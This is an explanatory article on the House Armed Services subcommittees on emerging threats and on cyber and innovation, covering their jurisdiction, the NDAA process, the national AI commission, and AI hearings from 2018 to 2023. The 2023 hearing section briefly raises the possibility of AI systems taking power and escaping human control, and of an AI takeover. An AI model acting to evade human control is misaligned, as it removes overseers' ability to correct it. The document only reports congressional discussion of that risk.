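# The House Armed Services subcommittees on emerging threats and on cyber and innovation, and their work on AI

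## What the subcommittees are and how they shape AI policy

The House Armed Services Committee oversees the US armed forces and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. Its main work is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. The act for fiscal year 2025 ran to 794 pages and authorized $883.7 billion, according to *Defense Primer* (2025), an explainer from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. It was the 64th consecutive annual NDAA. Because few bills pass that reliably, a member of Congress who wants a rule about military AI has good reason to try to put it in the NDAA.

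The committee has 57 members for 2025 and 2026, who divide work on the annual defense bill among seven subcommittees. Most subcommittees cover a kind of force or equipment, such as ships or nuclear weapons. AI fits none of these well, since similar software might sort drone footage or schedule engine repairs. The committee has kept AI with whichever subcommittee handles research and computing.

### Two panels, four names

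The House Armed Services Committee had a subcommittee on emerging threats (the emerging threats panel) until January 2021. Since February 2021 it has had a subcommittee on cyber and innovation (the cyber panel) instead. Each subcommittee has had two official names. In the table, "ranking member" means the most senior member of the minority party.

| Congress | Subcommittee that handled AI | Chair | Ranking member |
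|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2018) | Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Elise Stefanik (R) | Jim Langevin (D) |
| 116th (2019–2020) | Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Jim Langevin (D) | Elise Stefanik (R) |
| 117th (2021–2022) | Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems | Jim Langevin (D) | Elise Stefanik (R); Jim Banks (R) from later in 2021 |
| 118th (2023–2024) | Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation | Mike Gallagher (R) to April 2024; then Don Bacon (R) | Ro Khanna (D) |
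| 119th (2025–2026) | Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation | Don Bacon (R) | Ro Khanna (D) |

Between them, Stefanik and Langevin led the emerging threats panel from 2017 to 2020, when Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and the commission did most of its work. The panel also covered military intelligence, special operations and counterterrorism. On February 3, 2021, the House Armed Services Committee broke it up. In *Smith, Langevin Announce New Subcommittee for the 117th Congress*, published by the committee's Democrats, Langevin and Adam Smith, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the full committee, praised the old panel's work on cyber and AI but said they wanted "a more targeted focus". They listed "Artificial Intelligence Policy and Programs" among the new panel's subjects.

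The other half of the old portfolio went to a new subcommittee on Intelligence and Special Operations under Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, according to Defense One's *House Lawmakers Split Oversight of Cyber, Intel* (2021). Some reference works treat Gallego's panel as the continuation of the emerging threats panel. That is reasonable for special operations, but AI oversight moved with Langevin to the cyber panel. The Senate Armed Services Committee still has its own, separate Emerging Threats and Capabilities subcommittee.

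Stefanik moved to the cyber panel with Langevin and served briefly as its first ranking member. In 2021, House Republicans ousted Liz Cheney from their leadership and elected Stefanik to replace her. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that Banks, an Indiana Republican, would take over as the panel's ranking member. Banks had earlier co-chaired the committee's Future of Defense Task Force, which urged the Pentagon to give up older weapons and spend more on emerging technology.

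After Republicans won the House in the 2022 election, the panel got its present name and a new chair, Gallagher of Wisconsin, who led its July 2023 hearing on AI in war. Gallagher resigned from the House effective April 19, 2024. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the full committee, then gave the post to Bacon, Inside Defense reported. Bacon represents Omaha and is a retired Air Force brigadier general who specialized in electronic warfare. He kept the post in 2025, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Rogers Welcomes Members to HASC for 119th Congress*. His main complaint about defense technology is slowness, and Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense* quotes him objecting to strategies, pilot programs and demonstrations "with no meaningful follow-on production contracts".

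### What the cyber panel covers

The committee adopts its rules in each two-year Congress, and those rules set what each subcommittee may work on. Under the House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026), which members adopted in January 2025, the cyber panel handles "policy and programs and accounts" for AI, cyber security, cyber operations and forces, information technology, and science and technology. Science and technology includes research and testing accounts that serve the whole Department of Defense, apart from missile defense. For software purchases, the electromagnetic spectrum and electromagnetic warfare, the panel handles only the department's policy.

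The committee defines "policy" as statutes, regulations, directives and other institutional guidance, and "programs and accounts" as acquisition and modernization programs and the funding lines behind them. So on AI, the panel can propose both a rule for the Pentagon and a dollar figure for a project. The directives include the Pentagon's internal rules, such as Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

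The list has changed little since 2021, except that it no longer includes information operations, which are efforts to influence what an adversary believes. The House Armed Services Committee's *Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems* page from 2021 and 2022 lists them under the panel, but the current rules assign that policy to Intelligence and Special Operations.

The full committee has exclusive jurisdiction over ongoing military operations, the organization and reform of the Department of Defense, general acquisition policy, and technology transfer and export controls. On a plain reading, an inquiry into how commanders are using an AI targeting tool in a current war would start in the full committee, as would a bill to abolish the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office. Tactical Air and Land Forces has jurisdiction over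 fighter aircraft, and Strategic Forces over nuclear command and control, so AI inside either could fall to two subcommittees at once. Under the rules, the full committee's chair decides where a bill goes.

### From hearing to law

Suppose a member wants to require the Pentagon to test a certain class of AI systems before troops use them. The yearly cycle starts around the first Monday in February, when the president is supposed to send Congress a budget request. The committee then holds posture hearings, where officials explain the state of their programs and defend the request. The secretary of defense and the service chiefs appear before the full committee, and each subcommittee then questions officials about the subjects it covers. The cyber panel can also hold hearings with outside experts at other times of year. Hearings don't change the law, but they let members find out whether testing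 is lacking and put officials' answers on the public record.

The first legal text appears in the subcommittee mark, the part of the draft NDAA that a subcommittee sends to the full committee. According to the Congressional Research Service, the subcommittee chair drafts the mark, proposing text and funding levels, and members debate and amend it before the panel votes to send it on. The chair has the most influence at this stage. If Bacon likes the testing requirement, he can include it from the start; otherwise, its sponsor has to find a majority for an amendment. *Bacon Welcomes Members to Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation*, from Rep. Don Bacon's office, lists ten Republicans and nine Democrats on the current panel, so one Republican who crosses over can decide a vote.

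The full committee meets next, normally at least three days later. It takes up all seven marks together with a separate mark from its chair, which covers subjects that no subcommittee is responsible for. Thornberry (2021), a former chair of the committee, says this meeting usually lasts twelve to twenty hours, all of it open to the public. The June 2026 meeting lasted more than 14 hours, and the committee considered roughly 900 amendments (Rowe, 2026, *House committee approves War Department renaming*). That is about a minute per amendment, too little time to debate each one, so members gather the uncontested ones into packages, called en bloc amendments, and adopt each package with a single vote. An AI provision can therefore enter the bill with almost no public discussion, and its adoption in a package is weak evidence that most members hold a view on it.

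Two committee practices limit the amendments members can offer. An amendment that raises spending on one item often has to identify a matching cut elsewhere. An amendment that touches another committee's jurisdiction typically needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. For AI amendments, the waiver is likely to be the harder requirement to meet, because a rule for AI companies in general would fall under other committees' jurisdiction.

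The bill then goes to the House floor. Any House member may file an amendment with the Rules Committee, which decides which ones the House considers. It has sometimes allowed hundreds, and here too members pass many of them en bloc. The House could remove the testing requirement at this stage, or a member who isn't on Armed Services could rewrite it.

Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee writes its own NDAA, mostly in closed sessions. Both chambers have to pass identical text, so negotiators, mainly from the two armed services committees, settle the differences either in a formal conference committee or by trading drafts. Neither chamber can amend a conference report, so members vote for or against the whole text. If both chambers approve, the bill goes to the president. The AI sections of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 began this process in 2026.

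The joint explanatory statement that comes with the final text is the most useful document for tracking a single provision. A second Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025), on how to read the NDAA, points to the statement's list of "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted", which shows what the House or Senate passed but negotiators dropped.

### Orders that are not law

The panel can also use the committee's report, which skips most of the steps a bill goes through. The committee publishes this report to explain its bill when it sends the bill to the House. Some items in the report, called directive report language, instruct a named official to do something by a certain date, usually to brief the committee or deliver a study. Neither chamber debates or amends the report on the floor.

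Bill text and report language differ greatly in legal force, though they can look alike and press releases about a mark tend not to distinguish them. A section of the NDAA binds the Pentagon once the president signs the act, but has no force if Congress drops it before then. Directive report language never has the force of law, but according to the Congressional Research Service, agency officials "generally regard it as a congressional mandate" and act accordingly. They have practical reasons to do so, since the same members will write next year's bill.

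Directive language is probably the better tool for finding out how the Pentagon tests its AI systems, because it doesn't need the Senate's agreement and may bring an answer within months. The panel can forbid the use of untested systems only through bill text. The reports also contain non-directive items, which record the committee's opinion or concern but don't order any action.

### What the panel cannot do

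The NDAA authorizes spending but does not provide the money. The appropriations committees decide in separate bills how much the Pentagon gets. The Congressional Research Service calls the NDAA "a fairly reliable indicator" of what Congress will later fund, so the amount it authorizes for an AI program is a reasonable guide to the program's eventual funding.

The panel's jurisdiction covers what the Department of Defense does, buys and builds, so it does not regulate civilian AI. A company that sells a chatbot to the public is outside that jurisdiction unless it wants a defense contract, in which case conditions on military software can affect how its product works. Other committees sometimes attach their own bills to the NDAA because it is very likely to pass, so the final act may include a provision on civilian AI that the cyber panel had no part in.

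The panel also has little control over the text it writes, because the full committee, the House, and the negotiators with the Senate can each change or delete it. The full committee's chair can also take a bill away from a subcommittee if a majority of the committee votes to support this. Smith and Rogers, the two party leaders on the full committee, may sit in on the panel's meetings but have no vote there, which matters little because the full committee can change the text later.

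### The 2026 election and the panel's next leaders

Democrats won the House on November 3, 2026. By November 22 they had at least 258 of 435 seats, the largest House majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026) puts the number at 259 or more. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Smith will chair the full committee, as he did from 2019 to 2023, and a Democrat will chair the cyber panel.

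Bacon is retiring from Congress, and Denise Powell, a Democrat, won his seat, according to CBS News' *Democrats flip House seat held by Trump critic Don Bacon in Nebraska* (2026). The panel is also losing Jeff Crank, a Colorado Republican who lost reelection, and Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat who ran for the Senate and lost. Khanna, the ranking member, is the obvious candidate for chair. Langevin moved from ranking member to chair when Democrats took the House in the 2018 election. But the Arms Control Association names no new chair for the cyber panel in its December account of incoming leaders, and seniority does not guarantee the job.

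Republicans will need a new ranking member on the panel and a new leader on the full committee. House Republicans limit members to six years as a committee's chair or ranking member unless the party grants a waiver. Rogers has reached the limit and will not seek a waiver, saying "I don't want the position" (Yaffee, 2026, *Mike Rogers will not 'pursue a waiver' to remain ranking Republican*).

The cyber panel will continue only if the committee provides for it in its rules for 2027 and 2028. It probably will, since Smith created the panel in 2021. In the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026), he also calls for a revived subcommittee on oversight and investigations and promises scrutiny of the war against Iran, military deployments in US cities, and contracts with private companies. The contract reviews could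 reach the Pentagon's AI suppliers, but the statement does not mention AI.

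## Creating the national AI commission and hearing its findings, 2018 to 2021

The emerging threats panel's first large AI initiative was a commission to study the subject for Congress and the president. On March 20, 2018, Stefanik, who then chaired the panel, introduced a bill to create the commission. ProPublica's *H.R.5356* (2018) lists eight cosponsors, three of them Democrats, and BillTrack50 (2018) lists Langevin as a cosponsor. The House referred the bill to several committees, where it stalled, so Stefanik needed the NDAA to create the commission.

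### From the bill to section 1051

The panel unanimously approved its mark for the fiscal 2019 NDAA on April 26, 2018, Defense Daily reported. The mark was more modest than Stefanik's bill. It directed the secretary of defense to review AI and report back with recommendations, according to FedScoop. It also proposed a council of Pentagon officials to coordinate AI work, according to C4ISRNET's *A new council could advance artificial intelligence for the military*.

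The independent commission probably entered the bill after the panel finished with it. Under the panel's mark, the secretary was to consider the "methods and means necessary" to advance AI within the Department of Defense. The final law gave the commission the same task in nearly the same words, but for the United States as a whole, as NSCAI's *Solicitation of Written Comments by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) shows. On May 9, Senators Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, also introduced a bill to create the commission, but it died in committee, according to LegiScan's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). Stefanik was seven weeks ahead of them, so she has a good claim to the idea, but her panel's mark did not create the commission by itself.

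For the same bill, Banks offered directive report language that gave the secretary until April 1, 2019 to assess the effects of autonomous weapons spreading internationally (House Armed Services Committee, *En Bloc Amendments to H.R. 5515*, 2018).

President Trump signed the act on August 13, 2018. Section 238 required the secretary of defense to write a strategic plan for moving AI into operational use, and section 1051 created the commission. The leaders of six congressional committees on defense, intelligence and commerce chose 12 of its 15 members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, became chairman. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, became vice chairman.

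The act called for a first report within six months, according to *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018), an explainer from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. By Stefanik's account, the commissioners first met as a group about a year after she introduced her bill, when that deadline had already passed. They published an interim report in November 2019 and the final one in March 2021.

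### The Pentagon's new AI center

In June 2018 Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan ordered the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, to establish the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon later merged into the CDAO. The center's job was to get AI applications into use across the military services. The order came two months before the NDAA became law, so the panel cannot claim to have created the center, though Deasy testified that it fit with section 238.

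The panel questioned Deasy and Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, on December 11, 2018. The transcript is the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019). Deasy had a staff of nearly 30. He described two early projects, one to predict when equipment would need maintenance and one to help with disasters such as hurricanes and wildfires. Both were also supposed to produce shared data and tools that later projects could use.

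Porter was more cautious about the technology. She said AI systems needed enormous amounts of data that people had to prepare by hand. They also did poorly on data unlike their training data, so a system trained on internet images would generally do worse on drone footage. The systems could not explain their results, she added, and adversaries could fool them. She cited a Berkeley team that put tape on stop signs, which an AI system then read as 45-mile-an-hour speed limit signs.

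Stefanik asked whether the United States was falling behind. Porter said it was ahead but in danger of losing its lead. When Stefanik asked how she measured that, Porter pointed mainly to the strength of American universities and decades of federal research funding. These are reasons for confidence, but they are a weak measure of the country's lead.

Langevin had told an industry roundtable in June that the Pentagon's approach looked "disjointed, ad hoc". At the hearing, he asked what Deasy was doing to make sure the department owned the data it collected. When Deasy talked about formats and standards, Langevin told him, "You didn't answer my question." Deasy then conceded that the center was too new to have worked this out and would have to settle ownership case by case. Bacon, who now chairs the cyber panel, asked whether the Pentagon's buying rules needed to change, and Deasy said they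 did. The hearing ended after an hour because members had to vote.

### The interim hearing of September 2020

By its next appearance, on September 17, 2020, the commission had published more than 80 recommendations, and the House had put 11 provisions based on them into its fiscal 2021 NDAA. Schmidt and Work testified with fellow commissioners Mignon Clyburn, formerly of the Federal Communications Commission, and Jose-Marie Griffiths, a university president who led the commission's work on the federal workforce.

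Much of the questioning concerned who should run the JAIC. The commission wanted it to report directly to the secretary of defense instead of to Deasy. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said that the Pentagon's incentives worked against new technology whatever commissions recommended, and she asked for a structural change that would help. Work proposed moving the JAIC and creating a steering group of top defense and intelligence officials. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked why the department hadn't already moved the center, since it didn't need a new law to do so. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), Work replied that the Pentagon was happy with the center's progress under Deasy, "as they should be". This somewhat weakened his case for the move, which was that Deasy's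 office should concentrate on data and cloud computing while the JAIC concentrated on applications.

Anthony Brown, a Maryland Democrat, raised the problem of bias in AI targeting. He cited a federal study in which facial recognition falsely identified African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. He also complained that he had found almost nothing about diversity in the commission's first-quarter recommendations. Schmidt agreed with Brown about the problem. Griffiths called for testing algorithms against many scenarios and recruiting a more diverse workforce. Clyburn recalled trying an AI product that could not detect her face.

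### Where Langevin and Stefanik differed

The two leaders sponsored the same package of amendments and differed mostly in emphasis. Stefanik talked more about speed and competition with China. In March 2021 she said the Pentagon "must be willing to take on risk" and that Congress should support it. She also wanted less bureaucracy for contractors and said the military had to consider the future of systems that did not use AI.

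Langevin focused more on talent and safeguards. He argued in 2020 that keeping foreign students and researchers out "seems to play right into China's hands", and he asked the commissioners how to press other countries to adopt safeguards. Schmidt said he knew of no technical way to stop China from misusing AI for surveillance. Work mentioned a meeting that week at which officials from 13 democracies discussed the ethical use of military AI.

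Stefanik's and Langevin's views on AI overlapped. Stefanik called ethical principles and human oversight critical to public trust, and she worked with Langevin on legislation to keep technical talent in the country. Langevin wanted faster purchasing. After leaving Congress, he told the House Intelligence Committee that the winner of the AI race could gain a "potentially insurmountable advantage" (Langevin (2023), in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Jim Langevin*). He also urged Congress to lead on regulating AI and using it responsibly. Neither used these hearings to propose a binding limit on the military's use of AI.

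### The final report

The commission presented its final report on March 12, 2021, at a joint hearing of the cyber panel, which had by then replaced the emerging threats panel, and the House Oversight Committee's national security subcommittee. Schmidt, Work and Clyburn returned, along with Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist and the first head of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed investment firm. The 751-page report made more than 100 recommendations. Langevin counted over 50 that fell within the Armed Services Committee's responsibilities.

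Its main demand was that the military be "AI-ready" by 2025, with the foundations in place for using AI widely. The commissioners proposed a technology council in the White House, reporting to the vice president. They also wanted a steering committee inside the Pentagon under the deputy secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior intelligence official. They asked for $8 billion a year in Pentagon AI research by 2025, and for total federal spending on AI research to rise to as much as $40 billion a year.

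Clyburn said many of the government experts the commission first interviewed had since quit because they could not keep working on AI. She recommended military and civilian careers in software, data science and AI, so that specialists would not have to rotate out of technical jobs. Another proposal was a US Digital Service Academy, a tuition-free university whose graduates would owe the government five years of civilian work. A proposed part-time reserve of technologists would serve 38 days a year.

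Members liked the academy but found problems with it. Stefanik pointed out that the academy would take seven years to graduate a class, well past the 2025 goal. Clyburn said the reserve and larger scholarship programs would be quicker. Houlahan asked what the academy would cost compared with expanding existing officer-training scholarships. Work put the startup cost at $40 million, but the commissioners had no annual estimate. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, doubted that a five-year commitment would stop graduates from leaving for better-paid jobs.

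Members also raised the harder question of what the Pentagon should give up. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat on the Oversight subcommittee, noted that moving money from large weapons to AI would affect jobs in many members' districts. Work said the report did not address this specifically. Moulton asked in writing whether the Pentagon could meet the commission's goals without taking money from older systems. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Schmidt answered that the report did not name any system to retire. The report left that politically difficult choice to Congress but offered a general test: the Pentagon should give up a system if making it work with AI would cost too much or achieve too little.

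Khanna asked how people would keep control over defense decisions. Work cited Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, and concluded that a human would always make decisions over human life. The directive is looser than that, because the Pentagon can decide how much judgment is appropriate for a given weapon. Khanna's time had run out, and nobody pressed Work on the difference. The firmest limit Work described was on nuclear weapons, where the commission wanted the United States to declare that machines would never have authority to order a preemptive strike, and to ask its rivals to agree.

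### What reached the law

Langevin told the March hearing that the fiscal 2021 NDAA included 13 provisions based on the commission's first-quarter recommendations, most of them about the workforce. The commission had attached draft legislative text to its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), so the panel's leaders did not have to turn the report into a bill themselves.

The change at the JAIC is the clearest example of the panel's influence. The commission recommended moving the center, and Langevin and Stefanik helped get the move into the House bill. In September 2020, Houlahan was still asking for arguments that might persuade the Senate. The final act gave the center a new reporting line, which Work called "a strong first step". Schmidt still wanted the Pentagon's AI work to report at a higher level and have more resources.

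The workforce provisions are harder to trace individually. Griffiths had praised several in the pending bills, including AI training for human resources staff, part-time jobs for university faculty in government laboratories, and a military aptitude test that would measure computational thinking. Langevin did not list the 13 that became law, so his count is good evidence that the package succeeded but doesn't show whether any particular item passed.

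The panel and the commission had less to do with other AI provisions. The commission wanted a national research resource that would give universities and small companies access to computing power and data. Congress used the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act to order a task force to plan one. That act became part of the fiscal 2021 NDAA but came mainly from the House Science Committee. The Pentagon's AI education strategy, a favorite project of panel member Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat, goes back to section 256 of the fiscal 2020 NDAA, which Congress passed before the commission made its first-quarter recommendations. The Digital Service Academy was still a proposal in March 2021, and its supporters planned to pursue it through a separate bill by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

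### The commissioners' commercial interests

Several commissioners had a financial stake in the industry they were advising Congress about. When Schmidt testified in September 2020, Langevin introduced him as technical adviser to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Andrew Moore, who led the commission's research work, worked at Google, and Louie was a partner in a venture capital firm. The commission advised the Pentagon to spend more on AI and to favor commercial products.

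Virginia Foxx, a North Carolina Republican on the Oversight subcommittee, challenged Schmidt in March 2021 about 5G wireless networks rather than AI. She said that a plan to share military radio spectrum would reportedly benefit Alphabet. Schmidt replied that he no longer worked there but had "a large stock position", and that Alphabet was not then benefiting from any of the 5G activities. He answered Foxx's question but not the wider objection, because Alphabet also sells AI and cloud computing.

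The best defense of the commission's membership is that the AI expertise was in industry. In written answers after the 2020 hearing, the commissioners said that private investment in AI far exceeded federal research spending and that companies produced many of the major breakthroughs. Clyburn took a similar view of the proposed technology reserve, answering Houlahan's question about conflicts of interest among reservists from private companies by saying that vetting should address them and that the partnership was "worth some of the risks".

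Open meetings would have made the commissioners' interests easier to judge. The commission held its first public meeting in July 2020, after a federal court ruled that it had to follow the law on advisory committees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bureau Of Cyberspace Security And Emerging Technology* (2020). It had issued the recommendations behind the NDAA package four months earlier.

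## The July 2023 hearing on AI in war

Gallagher took over the cyber panel in early 2023, soon after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT made the public familiar with large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. Under Langevin, the panel's AI hearings had mostly been about offices, staff and budgets. On July 18, 2023, Gallagher held one on the use of AI in war. It lasted ninety minutes, and ten members questioned three witnesses. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), Gallagher banned acronyms and jargon so that the average American could follow.

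Gallagher had already held a broader hearing on February 9 about whether the Pentagon was ready to deter and defeat America's adversaries. Its record, the House Armed Services Committee's *The Future of War* (2023), includes a USA Today op-ed he wrote with Khanna. The panel returned to AI on March 22, 2024, four weeks before Gallagher left Congress. The committee published that hearing as *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2024).

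### Three possibilities

Gallagher began with the Korean War, in which, the historian David Rees wrote, one side had the firepower and the other the manpower. He then named three ways AI might change war. It could make war more destructive, or less dangerous for American troops by keeping more of them out of combat. The machines also "might somehow take power" and escape human control, a possibility with no equivalent in the early Cold War.

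Members spent little of the hearing on any of these. Most of their questions were about staying ahead of China, which led to discussions of data, purchasing, foreign students, export controls and allies.

Slotkin came closest to the first possibility when she asked what kept the witnesses up at night. Kitchen, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said his main near-term worry was an enemy using AI to make its supply lines and back offices more efficient. Wang, the chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, described Chinese investment in drone swarms and in radar that could jam American sensors. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether AI weapons would spread more widely than nuclear weapons had. Wang expected AI to have a similar impact but to be available to nearly everyone, and noted that the United Arab Emirates had put a language model online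 for anyone to download. Kitchen called this "instant proliferation", though he thought military uses would still depend on military data. When Kim asked about a treaty, Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist, agreed that the United States should work with its allies but did not say what a treaty should contain.

Only one question dealt with protecting troops. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, asked how AI and sensors could help prevent casualties in training and elsewhere. Wang said that transporting fuel and supplies had been one of the largest causes of military casualties, and that self-driving vehicles could take over some of that work. Nobody asked whether leaders might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk, in which case the first two possibilities could both come true.

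Members raised the loss of control over AI three times. Gallagher mentioned the film *Terminator* while asking Wang whether the Pentagon's ethical principles could become a model for allies. Gaetz asked whether China shared America's interest in preventing an AI takeover, and Wang said it would be "a stretch" to put the two countries on the same team. Khanna asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person. Elon Musk had told him and Gallagher that it was five or six years away.

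The witnesses mostly dismissed Khanna's question. Wang called the concept ill-defined and said predicting dates could distract from current technology. He noted that AI systems still struggled with basic math, a weakness they have since overcome. Kitchen and Mahmoudian called Musk's timeline "aspirational", though Mahmoudian added that AI was heading in that direction and that safety research should keep pace. None of them explained how a military would notice it was losing control of a system, or what it should do then.

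### Wang's case: data, testing and new projects

Wang argued that the country that puts AI to military use fastest will win. He said the United States had an unused advantage in the 22 terabytes of data its military produced each day, most of which was wasted because crews overwrote hard drives or left them in closets. He wanted the CDAO to collect the data in one place, where workers could label it for training AI systems. Commercial models had been trained on almost no military data, he said, and would do poorly on military problems without it.

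Much of this is plausible, but 22 terabytes seems very little for a day's output from the world's largest fleet of military hardware. A single high-end hard drive could hold about that much in 2023. Wang also told Khanna that the contest over military data was "a jump ball", then said that the United States could build an "insurmountable" lead because it generated far more data than China did. He did not say how anyone had measured China's output.

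Wang's second proposal was to make testing a standard part of buying AI, so that the Pentagon would check every system against its ethical principles, which say that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Slotkin had described those principles as "real top-level stuff", and testing is an obvious way to make them concrete. But Wang did not say which tests a system should have to pass. Gaetz asked him to help the panel work out the core principles for testing, and Wang's written reply promised only to work on a "comprehensive, risk-based" framework.

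Wang also asked Congress to fund new flagship projects. He said the Pentagon had started none since Project Maven, an effort begun in 2017 to have AI analyze drone footage. The rest of his plan was more spending and more training for the Pentagon's workforce.

Scale AI stood to gain from nearly all of this. It labeled data for the government, was building a platform to test language models, and sold the Pentagon an AI tool for military planning. Wang described this work in his opening statement, Gallagher mentioned that the Pentagon was Wang's customer, and The Washington Times (2023) noted the company's military business. But members did not ask Wang how this interest might affect his advice, and they had no witness who would argue against buying more military AI.

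### Kitchen's case: an American opening, with risks

Kitchen told the panel that a year earlier he would have said the United States led in algorithms and China led in data, with hardware undecided. He had since become more optimistic, because American researchers dominated the science behind the new language models and export controls were restricting China's access to advanced chips. The models learned largely from the open internet, so the data China had collected on its own citizens might matter less, and he hoped censorship might make that data worse.

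He also expected AI to make the United States rich enough to pay for a stronger military. He cited a McKinsey estimate that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. That estimate includes gains to China, so it is weak evidence that the United States would gain an economic advantage over other countries.

Kitchen warned most urgently about disinformation and cyberattacks. He said almost anyone could now produce convincing fake images and video, and attackers could use AI to write and automate malicious code. When Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, asked about ransomware, Kitchen said the war in Ukraine had limited it because Russia had put criminal hacking groups to work there. He expected another surge, helped by AI, if the fighting slowed.

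Kitchen's written statement, *AI Is a National Security Lifeline* (2023), covered the dangers of military AI in more depth than the hearing did. It listed four long-term problems: handling the amount of knowledge AI produces, understanding how AI reaches its decisions, knowing when to trust it over human judgment, and dealing with weapons that pick and attack targets on their own. Kitchen called the last perhaps the most contentious, but no member asked about it directly. At the hearing, he advised Congress to manage risks as they arose. He said guardrails mattered but should not be a hurdle the country had to clear before it could begin.

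### Mahmoudian's case: from principles to procedures

Mahmoudian worked for DataRobot, an AI software company, but testified in a personal capacity. She thought the Pentagon had good principles but lacked the procedures to apply them. In *Testimony of Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Global AI Ethicist*, Mahmoudian (2023) proposed rules for every stage of a system's life, from collecting data through training and testing to monitoring it in use, that would make clear who was responsible for the system and its results. She recommended the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework or something similar. She wrote that methods for finding bias and explaining an AI system's decisions already existed, but that few developers used them routinely.

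Mahmoudian wanted training to fit people's jobs, so that senior officers would learn what AI can and cannot do while data scientists would get technical instruction. She was firmer than the other witnesses on lethal decisions, saying that AI could supply information but humans had to make the judgment. Gaetz objected that so much oversight would make AI hard to use on a large scale. Mahmoudian replied that a standard process would help, since the Pentagon could reuse it for each new system.

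That answer is fair for paperwork and testing, but it works less well for human review of individual decisions, because more decisions require either more reviewers or less time on each decision. When asked about purchasing, Mahmoudian said the military was outside her expertise. No witness on the panel had run AI testing inside the armed forces.

All three witnesses could support faster purchasing, and C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023) opened with the complaint that purchasing was too slow. Mahmoudian argued that AI tools can go out of date while officials are still deciding whether to buy them, because the data the tools process in use changes. She wanted quicker purchases with proper evaluation, but nobody discussed what to do when speed and evaluation conflicted.

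### Gallagher, Khanna and the question of a pause

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He spoke with Gallagher and Khanna the week before the hearing and argued that China was on "Team Humanity", since an AI takeover would threaten its government too. Gallagher disagreed. He told the hearing that if the Chinese Communist Party won the AI competition, it would probably use the technology to perfect a surveillance state and export that model. He repeated the point in a press release that WisPolitics carried.

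Nobody at the hearing proposed a pause. Gallagher did not argue against one directly, but his view of China was hard to reconcile with one. He closed by entering into the record an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and read from it a strategy borrowed from Ronald Reagan, "we win and they lose". He was still interested in safeguards, and wanted the United States to agree on them with its allies first and then gradually bring in other countries. He also worried that Chinese companies could buy fairly advanced chips despite the export controls.

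Khanna shared the goal of an American lead and opened by asking what investments and standards it would take. He showed more interest than Gallagher in formal controls, asking whether the Pentagon should limit access to some kinds of AI through clearances, as it does for nuclear technology. Wang said that existing secrecy rules would cover models built with classified data, and he was not sure more was needed. His answer leaves out powerful models that companies build without classified data.

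### Did China spend three times as much, or ten?

Khanna said in his opening statement that, as a percentage of its military budget, China was spending "almost 10 times as much" on AI as the United States. Wang said China was on track to spend about three times as much on AI as the US government. He later gave the same threefold ratio for military AI, and said China's military spent 1 to 2 percent of its budget on AI while the Pentagon spent 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

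The two ratios are compatible because the American military budget is much larger than China's. China announced a defense budget of about $225 billion for 2023, and the Pentagon had about $816 billion for that fiscal year. Applying Wang's percentages to these budgets gives the following amounts.

| | Defense budget | Share spent on AI, according to Wang | Implied AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $225 billion | 1–2% | $2.3–4.5 billion |
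| United States | $816 billion | 0.1–0.2% | $0.8–1.6 billion |

At the midpoint of each range, China's share is ten times the American share and its spending is about 2.8 times American spending, so Wang and Khanna could both be right.

The agreement shows only that the numbers are consistent with each other. Within Wang's ranges, China could be spending from 1.4 to 5.5 times as much as the United States. He gave the panel no source for the percentages and did not define AI spending. A drone that uses AI to navigate could count in full, in part or not at all, and the choice could easily change the result. China's official budget probably also leaves out some military spending. Wang's estimate is best read as a rough guess that China was spending more, and it should not have carried much weight in deciding how much money the Pentagon needed.

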